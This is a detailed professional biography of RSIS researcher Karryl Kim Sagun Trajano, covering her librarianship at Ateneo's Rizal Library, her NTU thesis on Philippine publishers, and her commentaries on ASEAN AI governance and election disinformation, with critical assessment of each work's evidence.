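# Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano: professional biography of an RSIS researcher on emerging technology

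## Education and library work in the Philippines

Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano studies emerging technology as a Research Fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank on security affairs within Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. She works in RSIS's Future Issues and Technology (FIT) research cluster, which covers science and technology topics related to national security.

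Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano studied and practised librarianship in the Philippines before taking a doctorate at NTU. She moved from librarianship to the subjects listed on her Lowy Institute author page, which are artificial intelligence, space, quantum technology and novel energy sources. Several of her articles concern the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

Her publications appear under different names. Her library papers from 2011 to 2014 appeared under Karryl Kim Sagun, with or without the middle initial A. Her current work appears under Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, which RSIS shortens to Dr Trajano. An entry for *Karryl Kim A. Sagun* in a computer-science author index lists only three papers, dated 2011 to 2024. RSIS has relabelled older articles, so its catalogue credits a 2013 paper by Sagun to Sagun Trajano. A biography on the website of BINUS, an Indonesian university, misprints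 her name as *Karryl Lim Sagun Trajano*. Compiling her bibliography therefore requires searching under Sagun, Sagun Trajano and Trajano, then removing duplicates.

### Degrees and first jobs

She earned both her Philippine degrees at the University of the Philippines Diliman, a Bachelor of Library and Information Science in 2007 and a Master of Technology Management in 2011. Library and information science trains people to select, catalogue and preserve information and help others find it. It leads to a licensed profession in the Philippines, and Dizon, Sagun and Alfiler (2011) put the number of registered librarians at 6,201 in *Quo Vadis?*. Technology management trains people to choose, introduce and run technology for an organisation.

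In her undergraduate thesis, *Factors influencing the pursuit of a Master's degree* (2007), Sagun examined why people go on to a master's in library and information science. She found little Philippine literature on the question. Kathleen Lourdes B. Obille advised the thesis. Sagun's own master's was in a different field.

Before working in a library, she was a copyright associate at a fashion publishing company and then a sales coordinator for medical books, according to her blog interview in *Filipino Librarian* (2013). She named neither employer. TMC's *Featured Alumni*, an undated note from the university's technology management school, mentions only a connection with the publishing industry.

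### Posts at the Rizal Library

Sagun said in the interview that she started work at the Rizal Library of Ateneo de Manila University in 2010. She had nearly three years in the profession by June 2013, according to the interview's introduction, so she probably started in the second half of 2010.

A 2009 survey by Sagun's colleague Fernan Dizon found that 60% of users were satisfied with the library and 30% very satisfied, but many did not know what it offered. About 67% were unaware of or unfamiliar with inter-library loan, 58% with the instant-messaging reference service and 27% with off-campus access to electronic resources. Sagun's *Minimal Resources with Maximum Impact* (2014) says these results prompted the library to start marketing and to hire a full-time Assistant to the Director for Special Programs and Events, a new post. Lourdes T. David, then the library's director, first had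 Sagun work in every section over two months. Sagun later admitted that her cataloguing had become very rusty.

She later took on reference work, answering readers' questions and guiding their searches, and in June 2013 she described it as a recent assignment. A year later her author note gave her title as Head Reference Librarian, alongside the events post, while TMC gives it as Reference Librarian. *Libraries aim to strengthen relevance amid changing trends* (2012), an article in Ateneo's student newspaper, The GUIDON, called her Assistant Director, a more senior title than the one she held. In that article she spoke for the library on digitisation, microfilm and earthquake drills, so her job evidently went beyond promotion.

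She still listed Ateneo as her affiliation in June 2014. According to the alumni note, written after she became a doctoral student, she had spent four years in the profession, which suggests she left later that year.

### The promotion campaign

The library's marketing effort began before she took up her post. The GUIDON's *Rizal Library research gets published in int'l journal* (2012) dates the planning to 2007 and the first measures to 2009. By March 2010 the library had 370,000 printed volumes and an electronic collection of 45,000 e-books, over 20,000 e-journals and 18 databases. Readers made little use of most of it. David responded with relationship marketing, in which staff make themselves visible and keep in touch with readers instead of advertising a product. The first plan focused on teachers, in the hope that they would encourage their students to use the collection too. Librarians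 trained faculty members in the databases, sent them regular announcements and asked each department for a collection plan.

Sagun wanted to approach the students directly and told The GUIDON that the faculty were already saturated. In 2011 the library launched BookBench, a student organisation with Sagun as its moderator, and let its members help design the promotion. They trained other students in a programme called Library 101, held e-book review contests and free film screenings, and kept a corner of recommended books on a monthly theme. Prizes came from the library's supplies or from donors and database vendors.

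Sagun also worked on the language libraries use. Reference librarians had noticed that readers found the names of services unfamiliar and intimidating. Sagun called this jargon "librarianish" and began translating it. Readers' advisory, in which a librarian helps someone choose what to read, became "Loan a Librarian".

Until 2011 the library's social media accounts mostly carried formal notices about closures and holidays. Afterwards staff posted quotations, questions and contests, and wrote as if the library were a person, whom students nicknamed "Rizzie". They also used internet memes (stock joke images whose captions anyone can rewrite). The abstract of her 2013 paper on the memes, in the RSIS catalogue, says the library first opened social media accounts, then built up a following, and only then made the memes and measured the response. A meme about off-campus passwords drew 406 likes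 and 285 shares. Another, for student assistant jobs, brought 91 applications in a semester, while earlier openings had attracted almost none.

The library also staged stunts. At a college fair, it offered students a free photograph in a Star Wars booth if they signed up for an off-campus password, and nearly 200 did so within a few hours. A BookBench member lent a life-size toy bear, which served as a "visiting librarian" and eventually had its own Twitter account. A magazine for new students explained the dress code in a fashion feature.

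Sagun reports the following changes:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Off-campus database password requests | 1,417 | 1,972 |
| Readers' advisory, renamed "Loan a Librarian" | about 5 users a year | 52 sign-ups in two weeks |
| Facebook followers | 2,000 (2010) | over 8,000 (2014) |
| Twitter followers | 900 (2010) | almost 7,000 (2014) |
| BookBench members | 10 (2011) | over 150 (2014) |
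| Database searches | 541,371 (2008–09) | 6,900,997 (2013–14) |

### How far the figures go

Every row compares the library with its own past. The study had no control, such as a similar library without a campaign or a group of students who had not seen the memes. Other things were also changing, including the size of the electronic collection, whose growth could by itself raise the number of searches.

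The password figure seems the most solid, and 555 more requests is indeed a rise of 39%. But the paper gives no dates for either count, and the library was promoting passwords in several ways. The Star Wars booth alone produced nearly 200 sign-ups. If the second count includes them, the booth accounts for about a third of the increase that the paper attributes to a meme.

The paper reports growth of 2,500% for "Loan a Librarian", but going from 5 to 52 is an increase of 940%. Sagun may have used a base of 2, which would give exactly 2,500%, instead of the average she printed, though this is a guess. The figures also cover different periods, since the 5 is a yearly average and the 52 is from the fortnight after the launch, when curiosity would have been highest. Even so, 52 people signed up for a service that hardly anyone had used, and background growth is unlikely to explain such an abrupt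 change. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the campaign had an effect, but the effects of the new name and the meme can't be separated because they were introduced together.

The figures for database searches are the weakest of the set. The paper's conclusion gives 541,371 as the library's total for 2008–09, but the same number appears earlier as the count for undergraduates only, and the library had no graduate figure for that year. By 2010–11 the three groups of users together had made about 1.9 million searches. The rise from that figure to 6.9 million is about 3.6-fold, compared with nearly 13-fold from the baseline in the conclusion. Even the smaller ratio assumes that the library counted searches the same way throughout, but the paper describes only the later total as off-campus searches.

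The student group and the memes also came too late to cause the first jump in undergraduate searches. Those searches more than doubled between 2008–09 and 2009–10, to 1,324,025, before BookBench existed and probably before Sagun had joined the staff. They grew by only 11% the following year. The group and the memes could have contributed to the growth from 2011 to 2014, but the paper does not break those years down by user group.

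Follower counts measure the size of an audience but are weak evidence of library use. They also leave out people who were seldom online. One such first-year student told The GUIDON that he had missed the promotions and wanted the library to be more visible on campus, and David conceded the point.

Sagun concluded that a small promotion budget does not hinder results, but the budget in her paper excluded the salary of the full-time employee who ran the campaign. Without that salary, the activities were cheap, and modest gains would have justified them. *Use of Memes in Libraries*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, cites the Rizal Library as a success but warns that a library looks out of touch when it uses a meme past its peak.

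### Papers and projects with other librarians

David was Sagun's main collaborator on the marketing research. In *Increasing awareness and use of the library's resources and facilities*, David and Sagun (2012) compared use by faculty, graduate students and undergraduates before and after the programme and found a marked increase. (The publisher's citation lists her as "Kim A. Sagun".) David wrote the paper in early 2011, and the two gathered the data together. Sagun described her contribution as first-hand experience from running BookBench. They presented the work at a conference in Athens before the journal *Library Management* published it.

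The 2012 article has the same before-and-after design and limits as the later paper. The indicators of success listed in The GUIDON included the founding of a student library club, the creation of Sagun's own post, and greater use of electronic resources. Only the third measures an effect on readers, since the first two are steps in the programme. Sagun told the newspaper that she had not expected the research to be published, but that it was worth doing because the library would act on it. David later joined the Board for Librarians, according to a Rizal Library conference programme. The board makes policy for the profession in the Philippines.

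Sagun also worked on the Singapore and Philippines version of 23 Mobile Things, a free, self-paced online course that teaches library staff to use phones and tablets in their work. Jan Holmquist and three colleagues developed the original in Danish. In *Announcing #23mobilethings*, Holmquist and Stephens describe an English version that Holmquist was building with two librarians at the State Library of New South Wales. Others then adapted the course, and in *Research Update*, Stephens (2014) counted at least ten versions, including the one for Singapore and the Philippines. Sagun's 2014 author note lists that version as her most recent collaboration but does not specify her role.

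An earlier paper, *Quo Vadis?*, bears more directly on what she did next. Dizon and two Rizal Library colleagues presented it at a conference in Putrajaya, Malaysia, in June 2011. They pointed out that no Philippine university offered a doctorate in library and information science, although draft national standards called for the head of an academic library to hold a doctorate in some field or be working towards one. A librarian with a master's degree could go abroad or take a doctorate in another subject at home. The three posted a call on two websites for Filipino librarians and received 39 replies, mostly from people who had chosen education or educational management at a Philippine university.

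The respondents chose themselves, so the percentages describe only those 39 people. The text also says that five respondents studied abroad and that most took their degrees at the University of the Philippines, but the appendix lists seven abroad and eight at that university. The central point does not depend on the survey, however, and Dizon and colleagues urged the University of the Philippines to lead in setting up a doctoral programme. They reported that those who had studied abroad did so on scholarships. Sagun also went abroad, to NTU, for a doctorate in information studies.

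## Doctoral research and posts at Nanyang Technological University

Sagun earned her doctorate at NTU's Wee Kim Wee School of Communication and Information. No public source gives the date she enrolled, but she probably started in late 2014 or early 2015. She was still at Ateneo in June 2014, and by March 2015 she and Brendan Luyt, the associate professor who supervised her thesis, were collecting data on a Singapore bookshop. She signed the thesis on 18 April 2019 and thanked Luyt for four years of "academic banter".

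She credited David, her former library director, with pushing her to do a PhD. The Philippines still had no doctoral programme in information studies when she finished.

Sagun's thesis, *Book Mavens of Manila* (2019), is about how small, specialised publishers in the Philippines work at a time when print and digital books coexist. She told the publishers she interviewed that she was writing with librarians in mind.

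### Darnton's communications circuit

Sagun started from a model that the historian Robert Darnton proposed in 1982. Darnton compared research on the history of books to a tropical rain forest and wanted to bring some order to it. He drew the life of a book as a loop, the communications circuit, that runs from one kind of person to the next:

1. The author writes a text and looks for a publisher, while publishers also look for authors.
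2. The publisher draws up the contract, handles money and publicity, and deals with booksellers and the political authorities.
3. The printer produces the copies, using materials from suppliers.
4. The shipper carries the copies to the bookseller.
5. The bookseller sells them to the reader.
6. The reader influences what authors write, and authors are readers themselves, so a dotted line leads back to the start.

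Binders appear next to the reader because people in the eighteenth century often bought books as loose pages and had them bound to match their other books. Darnton put three outside influences in the middle of the loop: intellectual influences and publicity, the economic and social conjuncture (the state of the economy and society at the time), and political and legal sanctions. He said the three overlap and that he had separated them only for the drawing.

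Other historians have redrawn the circuit. Adams and Barker (1993) thought Darnton had paid too much attention to people, so they put the book itself at the centre. Murray and Squires (2013) adapted the model to digital publishing, where some people in the chain take over the work of others or push them out (disintermediation). Sagun kept Darnton's focus on people because earlier Filipino historians had concentrated on books. She objected that the later models described Western trades and did not show print and digital publishing together.

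Her literature review also mentions in passing Clark and Phillips's (2014) suggestion that a computer program might one day write books, but artificial intelligence plays no part in her four studies.

### How she studied the publishers

Sagun used interpretative phenomenological analysis, a method that Jonathan Smith introduced in 1996. The researcher interviews a few people at length about something they have lived through, and examines each case in detail before comparing it with the others. Smith and his colleagues recommend a sample of about three to six similar people. They call the method a double hermeneutic because the participants try to make sense of their experience and the researcher tries to make sense of their account.

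Sagun interviewed twelve publishers, three in each of four niches. The interviews, in a mixture of English and Filipino, lasted one to three hours and covered how each person had become a publisher and their best and worst experiences in the job. She never mentioned Darnton to them. She coded the transcripts first in the participants' own words and then by activity, grouped the codes into themes, and used the circuit to help interpret the results. Luyt, who came from neither the Philippines nor the book trade, reviewed her findings independently.

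Her choice of niches depended partly on who would talk to her. She had planned to include book pirates but dropped them after booksellers warned her that piracy was a large syndicated operation that the police sometimes raided. She also dropped trade publishers, who produce a general range of books, after one asked her to keep much of the interview off the record and another turned out to be going out of business.

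Sagun promised not to investigate sales or financial performance. This helped her get interviews, but it means most of what the thesis says about the health of these businesses comes from the publishers themselves. She was also something of an insider, as a former librarian with family connections in the trade, and she had worked with one of the interviewees at Ateneo. The method allows a researcher to retain such knowledge as long as she keeps it in check, and she disclosed her connections in the thesis.

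### University presses

For the first study, Sagun interviewed Rica Bolipata-Santos of Ateneo de Manila University, David Jonathan Bayot of De La Salle University and J. Neil Garcia of the University of the Philippines. All three were literature professors who ran their university's press and had written or edited books. Two of the presses had their own bookshops. Sagun concluded that the roles in Darnton's circuit can overlap, since one person can be author, publisher, bookseller and reader.

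She also found that a role can disappear and come back. The presses once did their own printing, which eliminated the external printer's role, but returned to outside firms when that became cheaper. Bayot had similarly tried e-books but stopped because they sold only about one copy a month.

Sagun and Luyt published this study as *Fulfilling the Cultural without Forsaking the Commercial* (2016). Sagun designed it, analysed the interviews and wrote the drafts, while Luyt gave guidance and edited. Their main finding was that Philippine university presses are under less pressure to support themselves than Western ones, and can therefore concentrate on their cultural role. This fits the University of the Philippines press, where the government paid the salaries, and Ateneo's press, which had not made money in ten years, which its president told Santos not to worry about. De La Salle's press is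 harder to reconcile with the finding. Bayot, a businessman, said that it had gone bankrupt and shut down, and that the university reopened it in 2012 with him in charge.

The paper and the thesis also differ on competition. In the paper's abstract, Sagun and Luyt describe a small industry with intense competition, but in the thesis Sagun calls the local landscape "not as competitive" because each press had settled on its own speciality. The interviews partly support both descriptions. The presses kept their trade secrets from one another, but Bayot turned to foreign authors to avoid competing for the well-known Filipino ones.

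### Comics publishers

The second study covers three independent comics publishers: Paolo Herras of Meganon, Jamie Bautista of Nautilus and Carljoe Javier of Anino. They complained mainly about bookshops. According to Bautista, the chain National Bookstore kept 40% of the cover price and made publishers deliver to each Manila branch separately. Bookshops also treated comics as magazines and took them off the shelves after 30 days.

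Bautista responded by distributing other small publishers' books along with his own, taking about 10% of the cover price. The three relied heavily on fan conventions, where Bautista said he could sometimes make three quarters of the money he needed to break even in half a day.

Sagun therefore added a distributor to Darnton's circuit and showed the publisher taking on that role too. Murray and Squires had already included distributors in their version, but her interviews add a reason why a publisher would take on the work: the existing channels served small firms badly.

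She went further and wrote that these publishers had revived a supposedly dying industry, but three interviews are limited evidence for that claim. Herras and Javier needed other work to support themselves, and in December 2018 Herras told her that he had left Meganon and did not know whether it would continue. She and Luyt published the study as *The industry avengers* in the journal *Convergence* in 2018.

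### Self-publishers

Mina V. Esguerra, Noreen Capili and Kimberly Villanueva wrote romance and posted their stories on Wattpad, a Canadian platform where people can publish and read fiction for free. Sagun found that traditional publishers had become involved again, even though self-publishing seems to need only an author and a reader. Publishers used Wattpad's public read counts to find popular writers, offered them contracts and sold printed editions of stories that were still free online. Signings and other events gave readers a reason to buy the printed editions.

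Villanueva's *The Bet* had 47.6 million reads by December 2018 and became a film, but Villanueva still worked in marketing at a college. None of the three could live on their book income, which Esguerra described as a little better than bank interest.

Sagun concluded that Darnton's outside forces can work against each other, as publicity and low purchasing power did here. She also concluded that posting on Wattpad does not make someone a self-publisher. Villanueva's publisher cut her text and decided when and where she would appear, while Esguerra financed her own print runs and chose the paper.

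### Children's publishers

The last group was Ani Rosa Almario of Adarna, Frances Ong of Tahanan and Segundo Matias Jr. of Lampara, whom Sagun interviewed in June 2016. Children rarely buy their own books, so she added a buyer between the publisher or bookseller and the reader. The buyer may be a parent, a teacher, a librarian or the Department of Education. This is probably her most useful change to the model, because the buyer can stop a book from reaching its readers even if they would have liked it. Matias said that the department had frozen its purchases of supplementary books. Ong's company sold stationery to get through the years when no orders came.

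Sagun also concluded from this study that Darnton was wrong to treat the outside influences as a single entity. Economic conditions and government policy strongly affected children's publishers, while intellectual influences, such as a preference for foreign books, mattered less. But influences can differ in strength and still overlap. A freeze on government purchases, for example, is a political decision that also hurts publishers economically.

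### What the thesis can support

Sagun chose not to merge the four circuits into one model of the Philippine book trade. She asked readers to treat them as cases in their own context, not as a general account. She acknowledged that the work centres on Manila, where most of the industry is, and left the rest of the country to other researchers for practical reasons. She spoke to decision-makers rather than ordinary employees, and left out textbooks, which made up 70% of the market in 2005.

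Sagun's evidence that roles overlap is good, since one clear case is enough to show it, but her claim that the circuit does not close is weaker. She argued that not all readers become authors and that some become publishers or booksellers instead. But Darnton's dotted line does not require every reader to write, and Sagun interviewed nobody purely as a reader. She acknowledged that readers would need a separate thesis.

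### Other papers with Luyt

The bookshop in the 2015 data was BooksActually, an independent shop in Singapore whose Facebook page had more than 31,000 likes. In *Cultured and popular literary circuits on Facebook* (2017), Sagun and Luyt examined how the shop presented print culture on Facebook. They took the idea of two circuits from the book historian Robert Escarpit. In the cultured circuit, educated people with time and money make and buy literature for one another. The popular circuit serves people who have literary taste but less training, time and money, and who have little say in what gets published.

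Sagun and Luyt collected 1,083 posts and kept the 415 that the shop had written, dated February 2013 to March 2015. They did a genre analysis, which means examining the purpose, features and structure of a type of communication in its social setting. They stopped coding at the 200th post because new posts no longer added to their categories.

Sagun and Luyt found that the page blurred the line between the two circuits, and suggested that booksellers and librarians could use social media to reach both. The study shows what the shop posted but not who read it, because they used likes and comments only as supplementary information. They also concluded that Facebook reaches a far greater audience, more efficiently, than other genres can, but they analysed only one page on one platform and had picked that page partly because it was so lively.

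The two continued to collaborate after the doctorate. RSIS lists their paper on polarisation on Wikipedia, a case study of the site's biography of Ferdinand E. Marcos, the Philippine president who imposed martial law in 1972. The Journal of Documentation published it online in 2023. Sagun also mentions Marcos in the thesis, describing how censorship under martial law held back comics and children's books.

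### Lecturer and Research Fellow

Sagun also held two posts at the Wee Kim Wee School. RSIS lists her as a former Lecturer in information management and in information sources and services, and as a former Research Fellow in science, environmental and health communication. The teaching was close to her library training, but the fellowship was in a different field. RSIS gives no dates, projects or supervisors for either post, and BINUS repeats the same details. The order of the posts is uncertain, and she may have done some of the teaching before she finished her doctorate.

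### Online harassment of women journalists

Edson Tandoc, with whom she later ran surveys of public opinion on AI, worked at the same school. Tandoc, a former newspaper journalist, studies how new technologies and audience feedback affect news selection, and how changing reading habits help false stories spread. Tandoc became the school's associate chair for research in July 2021 and was the founding director of NTU's Centre for Information Integrity and the Internet.

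For *The Digitization of Harassment*, Tandoc, Sagun and Katrina Paola Alvarez interviewed women journalists in the Philippines about the abuse they had received online. The paper came out in October 2021 and was included in the 2023 volume of *Journalism Practice*. Neither of Sagun's biographies connects it with the fellowship.

The journalists said the harassment regularly started from the top, then social media personalities and an army of trolls (people who post abuse to provoke or intimidate) carried it further, and ordinary users completed it. It affected the women personally, in their relationships and in their work. They coped in different ways and named other journalists, their employers and the public as sources of support.

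Interviews are a good way to learn how harassment affects people and how they deal with it, but they are less reliable on who organised it, because the targets see the posts and have to infer the rest. Tandoc and colleagues also wrote that online harassment follows the older pattern in which women journalists receive more abuse than men. That comparison has to rest on other research, since they interviewed only women.

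The paper has 63 citations in Scopus. It is also the clearest link between her NTU research and her later work, since RSIS now lists technology and disinformation among her areas of expertise.

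## AI governance work at RSIS since 2023

No public source gives the date Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano joined RSIS. The oldest RSIS item on her staff profile is a commentary of 14 August 2023, which she signed as a Research Fellow in FIT. An undated RSIS page about the cluster lists publications back to 2020 but nothing by her before that commentary. She probably joined in 2023, although new fellows can take some months to publish.

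In 2023 and early 2024 she hyphenated her surname as Sagun-Trajano. A search for "Trajano" at RSIS also returns Julius Cesar Imperial Trajano, who writes for the school on biosecurity.

### Her post and editorial duties

*Future Issues and Technology 2025* (2025), the RSIS cluster's review of that year, is the latest dated source for her title. It still lists her as a Research Fellow and adds biotechnology to her usual subjects. RSIS's *Future Issues* series includes an article on nuclear power for AI by Cayabyab, Ang and Trajano, dated 25 May 2026, so she was still writing with the cluster then.

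Benjamin Ang heads FIT. He studied law at the National University of Singapore and has master's degrees in business and in management information systems from Boston University. He also runs RSIS's Centre of Excellence for National Security and its Digital Impact Research team, and has testified to a Singapore parliamentary committee on deliberate online falsehoods. The 2025 review lists only one other staff member, Ysa Marie Cayabyab, an Associate Research Fellow who trained in communication research. With a team of three, FIT relies heavily on outside co-authors.

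Trajano and Ang co-edit the Science, Technology and Security bulletin. Each issue contains short articles by specialists on one technology. The first four covered AI (September 2023), space (January 2024), energy (June 2024) and quantum technology (April 2025). *Future Issues and Quantum* (Trajano and Cayabyab, 2025) introduced the fourth, whose contributors included a researcher from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Trajano and Cayabyab also edited the cluster's 2025 review, with Ang as adviser.

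She sits on the editorial board of LIBRES, an electronic journal of library and information science, her first profession. In 2025 she graduated with distinction from the AI Policy Clinic, a training programme run by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Her RSIS biographies list no other training in AI policy.

Much of her public speaking concerns elections. In June 2024 she told a Commonwealth Parliamentary Association conference why governments should act against AI-powered election disinformation, and in 2025 she discussed AI and Southeast Asian elections live on BBC News. In March 2025 she returned to her old field with a keynote on AI governance and information professionals at the De La Salle Medical and Health Sciences Institute.

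### Three articles on international rules

Trajano's first RSIS Commentary, *How ASEAN can Contribute to International AI Governance Frameworks* (2023), appeared shortly after ASEAN's members announced they would write a regional guide to AI governance. She compared three foreign models. The European Union's draft AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk, the United States' Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights listed principles to protect citizens, and China regulated content and made providers responsible for it.

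She expected a universal framework to take time because rivalry between the US and China would make agreement difficult, democracies and autocracies might disagree about what to allow, and countries behind in the technology might put development before regulation. In the meantime, she wanted ASEAN's members to share information, study expert and public opinion in each country, and combine the three models without stifling innovation. She also wanted them to join a UN oversight body once one existed. She later studied public opinion herself through surveys of Singapore residents.

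The comparison is weak where Trajano called the EU Act non-binding and wrote that the EU was trying to get its member states to sign it. The Act was non-binding only because it was still a draft. Once adopted, an EU regulation applies in every member state without separate signatures. ASEAN has no such procedure, a difference she adequately addressed two years later.

In her September 2023 commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Governance*, she discussed a comparison that Sam Altman of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General had both made between a future AI regulator and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). She noted that the physicist Alvin Weinberg called for nuclear regulation in December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the agency did not open until 1957. Secrecy had prevented an earlier debate. Because the public was already discussing AI's dangers,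 she thought governments could act sooner this time.

She drew three lessons for AI governance from the IAEA. A single international body could bring American, European, Chinese and ASEAN AI rules closer together. Governments, companies and researchers should exchange information regularly, as the nuclear agency's members do. Richer countries should help train poorer ones, so that AI doesn't widen the gap between them.

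She also acknowledged that someone can misuse AI from an ordinary office, while a nuclear plant is hard to hide. This difference would be a serious problem for an agency that relied on inspections, but her three lessons concern coordination, information and training, and they still apply fairly well. The office example also describes the use of AI better than its development, because companies train the most capable models in large data centres, which inspectors could find. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that apply nuclear precedents to AI and sorted them into four problem areas. Trajano's commentary belongs with the work on international institutions and agreements.

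She and Ang returned to the analogy in *We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now* (2023). The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, published the article on 8 December, and RSIS republished it six days later. They described two races, one between militaries and one between companies. In the military race, AI systems reacting to one another could escalate a conflict faster than people could follow, much as automated trading has caused sudden crashes in financial markets. In the commercial race, companies release tools before they have adequate safeguards. Their example was a man in China who lost 4.3 million yuan after a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) convinced him he was sending it to a friend.

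Trajano and Ang doubted that a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would work well for AI, because private companies develop much of the technology and can test it discreetly. They considered US-China cooperation key, but unlikely while each side saw the competition as an arms race. They therefore looked to pressure from other countries and international bodies, and asked regulators to hold companies responsible for testing their products.

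The argument is more convincing about companies than about militaries. A government can require a company to test a product before selling it in the country, but the authors wrote that militaries were unlikely to restrain themselves without outside pressure or the certainty of mutual destruction. Their model for such pressure was the campaign for net-zero carbon emissions, which they described as a demand on company executives, so it shows little about how to influence a defence ministry. They also used the arms-race language that they blamed for making cooperation harder.

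### Elections and disinformation

*AI and Elections* (2024), which Trajano wrote with Nuurrianti Jalli of Oklahoma State University, came out two days after Indonesia's general election of 14 February. Trajano and Jalli were surprised that the Indonesian election commission had left voters to tell real material from fake. They discussed a deepfake of Suharto, the country's late president, urging people to vote for the Golkar party, and an automated call in New Hampshire that imitated President Joe Biden and told people not to vote in the primary.

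They recommended detection tools that draw on local information, lessons from earlier campaigns in the Philippines, and AI policies written with academics, companies, the media and the public. They also wanted information professionals to use libraries and other public places to teach people about AI, since those people could pass on what they learned. This proposal is the closest to Trajano's experience of promoting the Rizal Library to students.

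The commentary came too early to judge how AI had affected the Indonesian vote, and it presented that election as something to learn from. It was less careful about the United States, stating that disinformation had demonstrably changed turnout and influenced final margins. It supported this by describing the tactics of the 2016 campaign, but that can't show how many votes changed.

A year later, Trajano's main concern had shifted to AI-driven microtargeting. In *Southeast Asia Faces AI Influence on Elections* (2025), published by The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, she and Adhi Priamarizki wrote that deepfakes had distracted people from this technique. Campaigns use it to send tailored messages to small groups through private channels or advertisements that don't appear on the sender's page. Outsiders rarely see the messages, so they can't easily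 check them.

Their main case was Prabowo Subianto, a retired general who used AI-generated images to recast himself as a cuddly grandfather. Young voters, who made up about 60% of the Indonesian electorate, responded well. This is good evidence that AI helped improve a candidate's image, but weaker evidence of covert microtargeting, because cartoon images shared openly can also win over young voters.

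The article also compares three countries' rules:

- Indonesia's Constitutional Court prohibited AI in political campaigning.
- The Philippines banned deepfakes but allowed other uses of AI if candidates disclosed them, and made candidates register their campaign accounts and websites.
- Singapore banned deepfakes of candidates, but only during the official election period and not in private conversations.

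Trajano and Priamarizki preferred disclosure to a complete ban, which they called "an easy cop-out". They pointed out that Prabowo's side turned to the image generator Midjourney when OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its tools. But that was one company's policy, and a national law would cover both products. Their other objection, that a ban might lead people to use AI in secret, is stronger, although disclosure rules are also hard to enforce for messages that only the recipient sees.

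RSIS dates this article 4 March 2025 in the profile and in its citation for Trajano and Priamarizki, but 2 April on the cluster's page and in the cluster's 2025 review. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because a website that collects articles had copied the full text by 10 March, with 4 March as the publication date.

On 1 May 2025 Trajano published a paper with Keith Paolo Landicho on AI and disinformation after the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar. The paper extended her work on false information in elections to disasters. Landicho had already written for RSIS on AI in humanitarian action and space technology in disaster relief.

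### The case for binding rules

Trajano made her fullest argument about regulation in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (2025), a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Soft law suits a region whose countries are unequally prepared to regulate AI.
2. A country that has enough technical and administrative capacity should move on to binding rules.
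3. Singapore has that capacity.
4. Singapore should therefore lead, and the rest of ASEAN can align with it over time.

Trajano wrote the brief alone. The confusion about its authorship comes from the cluster's 2025 review, which reprints a nearly identical version, with small changes in presentation, under Ang's name and hers, with Ang first. The review's list of publications and her RSIS profile both credit the original only to her. Two weeks before the brief, she and Ang published a separate paper on ASEAN's voluntary approach, *Soft but Ethical* (2025), which may have added to the confusion.

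For the first step, Trajano went through the ten countries that then belonged to ASEAN. She found no dedicated, binding AI law in any of them, but large differences in what they had instead:

| Country | Position described in the September 2025 brief |
|---|---|
| Brunei | Voluntary AI guide; personal data law nearly complete |
| Cambodia | Draft AI strategy, with public consultation from June 2025 |
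| Indonesia | Operators liable for AI as an "electronic agent" unless the user was negligent |
| Laos | Twenty-year digital plan; no specific AI law |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines; National AI Office since 2024 |
| Myanmar | Cybersecurity law that touches on AI indirectly |
| Philippines | Consent and registration rules for automated processing of personal data |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks, a testing toolkit and guidance for particular sectors |
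| Thailand | Draft decree with registration of high-risk systems and penalties |
| Vietnam | Binding rules for particular sectors |

This supports her view that one detailed law for all ten would have been unrealistic. Under ASEAN's AI guide of February 2024, each government can apply seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, at its own pace. The survey also shows that the region does not rely only on "soft law", since Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam already applied binding general laws to AI. *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia*, published by Fulcrum, the commentary site of Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, describes a similar pattern of soft law on top of hard law.

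The second step is the weakest. Trajano called binding regulation the next logical step for a country that is ready, "if global trends are followed". A country must be able to regulate in order to do it well, but that ability is not a reason to regulate. Global trends are also mixed, as the United States has been limiting the regulation of its big technology companies. Her better reason is that AI's risks are growing and gaps in the law allow abuse, such as deepfakes during elections. That reason also applies to less prepared countries.

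Her argument about Singapore's capacity was stronger. The government published national AI strategies in 2019 and 2023, wrote a governance framework for companies, and in 2022 launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems, but nearly all of this is voluntary. She cited the Cybersecurity Act as evidence that Singapore can enforce technology rules. She could also have cited the ban on deepfakes of election candidates, which she had discussed in The Strategist six months earlier.

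Trajano herself raised two objections to her conclusion that Singapore should lead. One is that ASEAN has no parliament with the power to make law, so nobody can turn a Singaporean statute into a regional one. She replied that ASEAN's members had already coordinated their cybersecurity policy. But that was cooperation between governments under a shared strategy, which is much easier to agree on than common legal duties. Her argument is stronger if other governments copy Singapore's law voluntarily. The ASEAN guide would not prevent this because, as CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* notes, it doesn't override national legislation.

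The second objection is that flexibility has served Singapore well. Trajano acknowledged that it keeps the country competitive and makes foreign partnerships easier, citing an agreement with Australia and a guide to AI for small states that Singapore launched with Rwanda. She answered that clear laws would make the region look trustworthy and attract investment. But flexibility and regulation might both attract investors, and she offered no figures showing which matters more. She also treated soft law as a stage that countries should move past when they are ready, which lets her praise ASEAN's approach while asking Singapore to abandon part of it.

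The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* suggests a middle course. It says soft rules give innovators room to experiment and keep ASEAN together, but could become insignificant without follow-through. It proposes a regional review of how members apply the principles, along with national AI offices and funding. These measures would be easier to agree on than legislation, but they would not give injured users grounds to sue.

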